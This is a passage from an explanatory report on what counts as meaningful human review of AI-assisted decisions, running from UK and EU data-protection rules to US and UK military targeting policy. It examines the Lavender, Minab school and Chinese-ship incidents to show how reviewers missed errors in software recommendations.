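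Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted some of the proposed changes. Their first compromise draft appeared to remove the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 22 October 2026). On 19 November a coalition of civil society groups, unions and academics was still urging legislators not to weaken the GDPR (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

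### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took its place on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British bank may now let software refuse loans with no human involved, as long as it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which could apply if a loan file contains a letter about an illness.

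Whether a human took part therefore matters less than in the EU, but a bank that classes its refusals as human decisions still avoids the four safeguards. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider one factor: how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. An assistant that rates an applicant's reliability is profiling, while one that finds the page with the salary on it probably isn't. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define certain kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

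The Act's rules for law enforcement come closest to addressing assisted review. In some cases, for example to protect an investigation, the police may withhold the safeguards if they reconsider the decision soon afterwards with meaningful human involvement. Whoever judges whether that involvement was meaningful must consider how far the conclusion reached on reconsideration came from profiling, so the drafters foresaw that the reconsideration might be automated too. The standard for the intelligence services is much lower. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so the loan officer, who can reject a decision with one click, would meet that standard even if she read nothing.

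Most organisations will take their cue from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March, lists what a human reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
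- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the data and other factors that the decision rested on.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The review also has to happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person. The ICO also wants a record of how the human took part. For assisted review, that record would be more useful if it showed which documents the reviewer opened and when.

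The last criterion has a gap: an officer who conscientiously reviewed everything the refusal was based on would still miss the sideways letter, because the system could not read it. The older advice to consider all the available input data would have covered the letter. The ICO calls its list non-exhaustive, so it could still fault the officer. It also has time to fix the wording, since it was consulting on the draft and a statutory code of practice is to follow. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said final guidance was expected later in 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

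### Must the reviewer be independent of the system?

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further than the ICO on this point in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement, and argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not simply shaped by the system's output. This account comes from *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), which Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser, wrote in a personal capacity.

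The committee's standard is not law. In its report, the committee also called for an AI Bill and an independent oversight body, but ministers have adopted neither proposal. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

One could object that every reviewer relies on information that has already been processed. A judge reads a clerk's memo. The applicant's bank statements come from another bank's computers, and the employer's letter summarizes a personnel file. If relying on processed information meant that a reviewer wasn't independent, no reviewer would be independent, and most decisions in a modern office would count as automated.

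The committee's standard still holds if "simply" is read as a real limit. Processing does not undermine a review if it would not hide the error the reviewer is there to catch. Suppose the draft refusal is wrong because the software missed the letter. A bank statement would still show a monthly salary. A human clerk summarising the file would probably have turned the page the right way up, but the system's own summary would leave the letter out again.

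An example in the ICO's guidance shows how the two standards differ. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The manager can judge independently whether the lateness deserves a warning. But if the clock is wrong, the manager is relying on the same wrong times that the software used. On the committee's standard, the review would be sound on whether the lateness deserves a warning but nearly worthless on whether the employee was late, unless the manager also asked the employee.

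Independence comes in degrees, but the law has to classify a decision as either automated or not. An officer who reads the summary and three months of bank statements has an independent view of the applicant's income but not of the debts. Requiring her to read all forty documents would remove most of the reason for having an assistant. A workable minimum is for her to check the reason for the refusal against evidence the system did not select. Here, she would look through the file for proof of employment, which is far less work than reading everything.

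The officer would need time for the review. Crick adds to the committee's standard that reviewers must have permission and practical power to act on their judgement within the time available. An officer who has three minutes per refusal and more cases waiting has the authority the ICO asks for, but will mostly approve the refusals.

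## Military targeting rules on human judgement

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces largely write their own rules on how people should check AI. They do so under the law of war, which binds commanders whatever software they use. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take feasible precautions, such as verifying that a target is what it seems to be.

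Suppose a headquarters uses software that combines drone video, phone signals and traffic data to propose targets. It proposes a lorry that has stopped twice beside a rocket store, with a confidence score of 94%. An aid agency has told the army that the lorry is delivering water pumps to the houses next door, but the message is in an inbox that the software cannot read. The officer who must decide whether to approve the strike sees only the route, the two stops and the score. The loan officer faced the same problem, but a strike cannot be reversed.

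A rule could protect the driver by specifying what the officer must see, how much time the officer must have, or where the officer's information must come from. Nearly all the rules that armed forces have published call for human judgement, oversight or control, but they leave these three points mostly unspecified.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that developers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense.

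A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Some autonomous systems are operator-supervised, so a person can stop an engagement. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, and a commander may exercise judgement over an autonomous weapon by deciding when and where to launch it.

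Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The United States Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers the reporting of these waivers. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems, such as operator-supervised weapons that protect a base or a crewed ship from incoming missiles, are exempt from the review.

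The word "appropriate" has no official definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is a fair reason not to set the same review time for every weapon. But the same phrase covers both a ship's crew facing a missile and an officer looking at a parked lorry, and it sets no minimum review time for the officer.

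The directive is more specific about the interface, which must be readily understandable to trained operators and give transparent feedback on the system's status. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. An operator could learn from such an interface that the software drew on video, phone signals and traffic data, but would not be required to look at anything else.

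The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area that the commander intended, or else break off or seek further input. It sets no minimum time for the human decision, and it is unclear how long a decision remains valid. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt for individual tanks.

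A person's role in targeting can also depend more on operating procedure than on engineering. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. A military could remove the operator's decision without changing the drone.

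### Software that only proposes targets

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". This exclusion is important for decision-support software, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Examples include Maven, the targeting platform Palantir builds for the US military, and Israel's Lavender.

Some tools that point out targets are still covered despite the exclusion. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system expressly includes weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators", as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. Coverage seems to depend on whether the software is part of a weapon.

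| Arrangement | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A drone's own software points out vehicles and its pilot picks one | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon system |
| Headquarters software proposes the lorry and an officer passes it to an aircraft crew | Probably not to the software, though it does apply to the crew's guided missile |
| The same software sends each approved target straight to an armed drone | Arguable, since software and drone may together form one weapon system |
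| The software picks a target and the drone fires unless an operator stops it | Yes, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |

In the second arrangement, the officer may know no more about the lorry than a drone pilot would, yet the rules on testing, interfaces and auditable data would cover the pilot's software but not the officer's. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security also finds it unclear how the present definitions classify AI that proposes courses of action to commanders.

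The missile counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator selected the target, and the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. The software identified the lorry and the officer agreed, so it is unclear whether the officer selected it. If agreeing after a glance at the score counts as selection, the arrangement needs no senior review. If it doesn't, the software and missile are together selecting and engaging targets by themselves, which is how the directive describes an autonomous weapon. In the SCHUFA case, the European court faced a similar question about credit scores and looked at how strongly the lender drew on the score. The directive has no such test; it requires that the operator retain control over the decision, which an officer with a "reject" button does.

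Bringing the software under the directive would have limited benefit. The lorry software would probably be classed as semi-autonomous, so it would get better testing and a better interface but no senior review. The directive is also meant to address a different kind of failure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* describes its purpose as reducing failures that could lead to unintended engagements, defined as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The officer intended to hit the lorry but had a false belief about what it was carrying, so it is doubtful whether the strike was "unintended" in this sense.

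Software outside the directive still falls under the law of war and the department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. The principles cover the department's AI in general and are no more exact than the directive. One requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care. Another requires them to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and calls for data sources they can audit.

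The uncovered category is large. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses Maven and that the Pentagon is giving it permanent funding. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) reports that a 20-person Army team working with Maven matches the targeting work of a 2,000-person team in 2003. Many people on the larger team were presumably doing clerical work. Still, an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* points out that a large group of planners with different expertise has checks and balances built in. One of those planners might have read the aid agency's message. A smaller team working from one shared display has fewer chances to notice that something is missing from it.

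### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

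NSPM-11 criticises rival powers for using military AI with little regard for human oversight, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its nearest substitute is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system would arguably meet that definition if a person watched its strikes and corrected the software after a bad one. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the memorandum, which places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

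The memorandum also orders a policy on AI in national security systems generally, due within the same 90 days. That policy may matter more for the lorry case, because it could cover target-proposing software even if the updated directive still excludes it. A classified annex was due at the same time, so some of the rules on such software may never be public.

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident, so that an ally would withdraw the use of its bases or airspace. Two of his six questions mentioned AI decision support. He asked how the new directive will prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and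 who is responsible for limiting the civilian harm that such systems may cause. In asking the first, he assumed that the directive should cover recommendations, which the 2023 text largely does not.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out part of what that involves. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give "adequate monitoring data" to the people controlling them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses.

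After a strike on the lorry, the records would let investigators see that the software had never received the aid agency's message, and the army could then connect the inbox. The officer would get such help before the strike only if "adequate" were read as requiring the display to show which sources the software had not searched. The draft also sets no minimum time and does not require a second source. Its provisions cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they may apply to decision-support software, although a fail-safe that restores manual control makes more sense for a drone than for a map display.

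Liang was uncertain whether the draft would win final passage. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon and would require it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. Under the Senate text, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check whether weapons work as expected against realistic opponents, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

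The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had not publicly announced a new directive, and the 2023 version remained the latest public text. The Pentagon has moved faster on plans for a new command to unite the military's drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for the command. The Pentagon wants to nominate its commander by 7 January and have the command working by October 2027.

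### From approving to monitoring

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US had revised its joint doctrine for targeting, the guidance its armed services share for choosing and striking targets. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, dates the revision's approval to April. According to the passage quoted there, the doctrine presents "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a development from systems with a human in the loop.

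Wondrasek reads this as the end of the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted words do not establish that, because "actions" could include turning a camera towards the lorry or adding it to a list of candidates. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco record that in March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The doctrine and Cooper's statement can both be true if the AI starts everything except the strike. If it starts the strike too, the weapon is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and normally needs senior approval, even if the doctrine permits it.

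Even for lesser actions, when a person only monitors the software rather than approving each proposal, the proposals they don't examine go ahead instead of waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes 200 proposals in a shift and the officer has time to examine 150. The other 50 would wait if each needed approval, but they go ahead if the officer only monitors. If one proposal in ten is wrong, about five mistaken actions are carried out unexamined.

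The argument for monitoring is speed, which is a serious argument when missiles are arriving. Cooper argued for AI tools on the grounds that they cut work from hours or days to seconds. Commanders could use some of the time saved to verify targets, but no US text requires this, and a unit could instead use the time to take on more targets.

### British policy and "human by exception"

The UK's policy on AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The British government has also promised meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". Meaningful human control requires that a person have the knowledge, time and power to influence a decision, rather than only a formal role in it. The British wording makes the amount of involvement depend on context,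 so it is close to the American wording.

The Ministry of Defence applies its promise of human involvement to weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". Taken literally, this leaves out software that identifies and recommends targets but does not attack them, as does Directive 3000.09. Yet the British Army is buying such software. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against military drones, reports in *Killing By Code* that 26 companies have won contracts under a scheme to develop AI for the "Decide" element of target acquisition. It calls the policy wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster decisions erode oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians. More civilian deaths are not inevitable, since better information could also prevent some mistaken strikes, but the policy does nothing to ensure that it does.

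Ministry of Defence slides that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism obtained in November 2026 describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The slides are not policy and may describe an ambition more than a working procedure. The phrase is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of human control. An official could more easily defend it as "appropriate human oversight" by arguing that routine targets need little oversight and difficult ones need more.

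That argument depends on who or what chooses the exceptions. If the software does, it will refer the proposals with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose it makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, and the 200 it refers include 70 of the wrong ones. A flawless reviewer would catch those 70, but no person would see the other 30. The lorry would be among those 30, because the software gave it a score of 94% and had no access to the message. Commanders could reduce the problem by also sending reviewers a random sample of high-confidence proposals, or by choosing exceptions on criteria other than the software's confidence, such as whether a target is near houses.

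### Ninety seconds with an ally's software

Coalitions add another difficulty, because one country's officer may have to approve a target that another country's AI has proposed. In a hypothetical scenario published in The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike that a partner's model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff spent sixteen hours building the case, but the commander has never met them. A legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, and the commander does not know whose standard applies. Australia has published general principles for military AI but no operational standard for such decisions, and NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", do not provide one either.

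The scene is fictional, but the article's suggestions are more concrete than any of the official texts. Before approving a strike, the commander would hear and acknowledge the confidence score, the model's identity and where its data came from. A second person would have to authorise any strike above a set level of expected harm. The legal officer would ask whether the unit could show that the target was lawful using evidence independent of the AI. For the lorry it could not, so the officer would have a reason to hold fire even without knowing about the water pumps. These are ideas for units to try in exercises, and none of them guarantees the commander more than 90 seconds.

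Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to check that new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Decision-support software may count as a "method" even where it is not a "weapon system". According to The Cove, legal scholars are debating whether such software needs a new review whenever its developer retrains or replaces the model. Without a new review, an army could approve a tool after careful tests and then use it for years with a different model.

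### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Jurist reports that the treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. The parties instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

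The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days earlier, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it had urged states to act. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. They argue that the existing laws of war did not anticipate automated decisions about targets. Russia contends that those laws already govern autonomous technology, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

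The duty to verify a target applies to a commander who uses AI, as Russia rightly says, but it extends only to what is "feasible". A military that builds its procedures around a 90-second window can then argue that nothing more was feasible in that time. Binding rules could close this gap by setting conditions for the human decision. The term "meaningful human control" suggests such conditions more clearly than "appropriate" judgement does, but by itself it does not specify how much time or what evidence a person needs.

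A treaty would not necessarily help the officer with the lorry either. The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and in this case a human intervened. Decision support falls under separate UN discussions on military AI, held in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those meetings, raises the use of AI to decide whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. If states banned weapons that fire without approval but did not restrict decision support, armies might employ more people to approve what the software proposes, since the ban would allow strikes that a person had approved.

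## Three military incidents: Lavender, the Minab school strike and the Chinese ship

The lorry and its water pumps are invented, but armed forces have already faced similar cases. The best known come from Israel's war in Gaza and from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Journalists and their anonymous sources supplied most of the details, so some important facts are missing or disputed.

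### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described how officers used it in Gaza. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Lavender's formal purpose was to mark everyone suspected of belonging to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior members, as potential bombing targets. According to +972 Magazine, it marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

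In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. This check could catch the software's mistake if it marked a woman, but not if it marked the wrong man. The army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone, or to look at the raw intelligence.

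Lavender made errors in as many as 10% of cases, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). According to Abraham, the army knew this because intelligence staff had manually checked a sample of several hundred marked people about two weeks into the war, and it then approved the system for wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were not militants. This is a rough estimate because people can disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group. The army also did not attack everyone on the list. By the army's own measure, an officer who approved every name unread would have been right nine times out of ten, so officers would rarely have learned on the job that their checks were too weak.

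Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 officers working ten hours a day could finish in under two weeks. The ten minutes and the 50 officers are hypothetical, but they suggest that longer checks were not plainly impossible and depended on staffing and priorities.

The officers could have read the raw intelligence in that time. This was only partly independent of Lavender, which had used the same material. If a file listed the wrong man's phone number, both Lavender and the officer would start from that mistake. But an officer who read the messages might still catch an error by Lavender, for example by noticing that they were all about a bakery. A source that Lavender had never used, such as an informant, would have been a better check.

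The army then bombed people whom Lavender had marked, often at home. According to The Conversation, a separate system called Where's Daddy? monitored them and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. Marking one person wrongly could therefore lead to the deaths of several people who were not on any list. Keating writes that Lavender's errors contributed to the high number of civilian casualties, but the reports give no count of the deaths caused by these errors.

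The Israeli military disputes much of this. +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), which printed the military's reply. The military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

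The two descriptions of the software may be compatible, because officers can use the output of a cross-referencing database as a target list whatever its official purpose. But the accounts do conflict on how officers checked targets. The military described what its directives require, while Abraham's sources described what they did and what their commanders let them skip. Logs of which files each officer opened, and for how long, could resolve the conflict, but none are public. Without them, the evidence supports only the conclusion that at least some officers approved strikes after checks too short to catch most of the system's errors.

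### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. US forces were using Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, object detection in images and generative AI among Maven's functions, and says that the user orders strikes.

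A US database still listed the Minab school as a military site years after the building had become a school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays reports that Maven adopted this outdated classification. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

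Maven also contains Claude, Anthropic's language model, and accounts differ on what Claude does there. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

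Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, described what reviewers would normally have seen. The school stood within a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the listing. If something had looked odd, they could have asked for software to compare the images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did. This account is based on usual practice, and what the reviewers actually looked at that week is not public.

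Plenty of evidence was available that did not depend on the target list. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and the school had its own website. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the US military also missed a warning of its own, an analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that the systems involved were not connected. The note closely resembles the aid agency's unread message about the lorry.

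The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a toll of over 170 and cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

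How far AI was to blame is still in dispute. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built and maintained the target list, and he argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg later reported that Maven recommended the site. This is consistent with the sources' account, because the wrong entry was in the database before Maven used it, and planners working from the same database with paper maps could have chosen the same building. But the report weakens any claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike, because the software passed the error on as a recommendation.

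It is harder to tell whether Maven's speed left people too little time to find the mistake. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen fixed sites like this one well in advance. Still, the first day was unusually busy. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which works out at about 400 a day after the first. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI-supported systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. The officials were speaking about the campaign in general, so this is a plausible but unproven explanation for Minab.

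The US military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the school. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human relying on the old listing would have made the same decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

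### Maven's check of its own sources

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which credits Bloomberg, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more intelligence from public sources and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

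Whether this adds an independent check depends on what the software compares a target with. If Maven rereads the same database entry, it will repeat any error in it. Comparing the entry with other military records is somewhat better, because one of them may contradict it or be suspiciously old. New satellite images and public listings are better still, because whoever made the original mistake didn't produce them.

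A re-check can also let more outdated targets through if reviewers stop examining the ones it passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 planned targets are out of date, and that reviewers working without the re-check find six and miss 14. A re-check that only compares military records flags three of the 20. If the reviewers now examine only flagged targets, 17 get through, three more than before. A re-check that brings in new images and public listings flags 12, so only eight get through even if the reviewers examine nothing else. Neither version would do any harm if the reviewers kept examining unflagged targets as carefully as before.

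Some of the changes to Maven are of the more useful kind, because they add open-source intelligence. At Minab, a flag reading "public listings show a school at this address" could have given a reviewer reason to stop the strike. If the reviewer then opened the listing and the new images, their judgement would be independent in the sense used here. A reviewer who saw only a message that Maven had found no anomalies would have a second output from the same platform but no new evidence. The reports give no figures for how many outdated entries the new version catches.

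Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the site from that day's plan, somebody still has to change the original record. Otherwise the next unit to use the database may find the same building listed as a military target.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the Iran war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Other outlets' accounts are based on that one article, which had four anonymous sources.

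The analyst worked for Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated the report.

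The analyst therefore knew that the answer came from a chatbot, but the commanders received a report that looked like any other. They treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they knew AI had produced the conclusion, so they had no particular reason to check it as they might check a machine's output.

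Somebody could have checked the report against the original intelligence about the manifest and looked for the nuclear parts. That intelligence was independent of the chatbot, since it existed before the chatbot processed it and came from another headquarters, Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is unknown how clearly the intelligence would have contradicted the report.

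Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a serious confrontation, but nobody can know whether it would have led to fighting.

The public does not know how officials caught the error. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a passage from CNN's article in which officials "dug deeper into the report" just before the operation and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, though this may only be a paraphrase of CNN's wording. No account explains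 what made them look, whether a rule required it, or which evidence exposed the mistake. They could have been doing a routine last check or following one officer's hunch. The difference matters for judging the safeguards, because a routine check would probably catch the next such error and a hunch might not.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Maritime Executive calls the mistake a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. That is possible, but CNN's sources, as quoted by other outlets, establish only that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. A misleading record in the intelligence it used could have caused the same error. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN.

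Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. The term may fit the analyst, who passed on the chatbot's answer, although no account establishes how much the analyst checked it. It fits the commanders less well, because they seem to have trusted what they thought was a colleague's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that long before AI, some intelligence officers failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where its data came from.

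CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Schuler said different organisations use different systems and safety procedures.

### A remedy for one failure may not fix another

In the two American cases, a person could still say no, which is most of what Directive 3000.09 would have required if it had applied to the software. The three reported failures were different. With Lavender, officers rushed their approvals even though they knew the system was fallible. At Minab, the list and the software shared an outdated record. With the ship, readers mistook an AI-derived conclusion for human analysis.

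| Change | Lavender | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time for each approval | Yes, if officers used it to read the raw intelligence | Only if reviewers looked beyond the target list | Probably, since a closer look did expose the error |
| Newer data | Little sign that old data was the main problem | Yes, if it reached the reviewers | No sign that the data was old |
| A label saying that AI produced the conclusion | No, the officers already knew | Probably not, since the error came from the database | Yes, it would have given commanders a reason to ask for the manifest |

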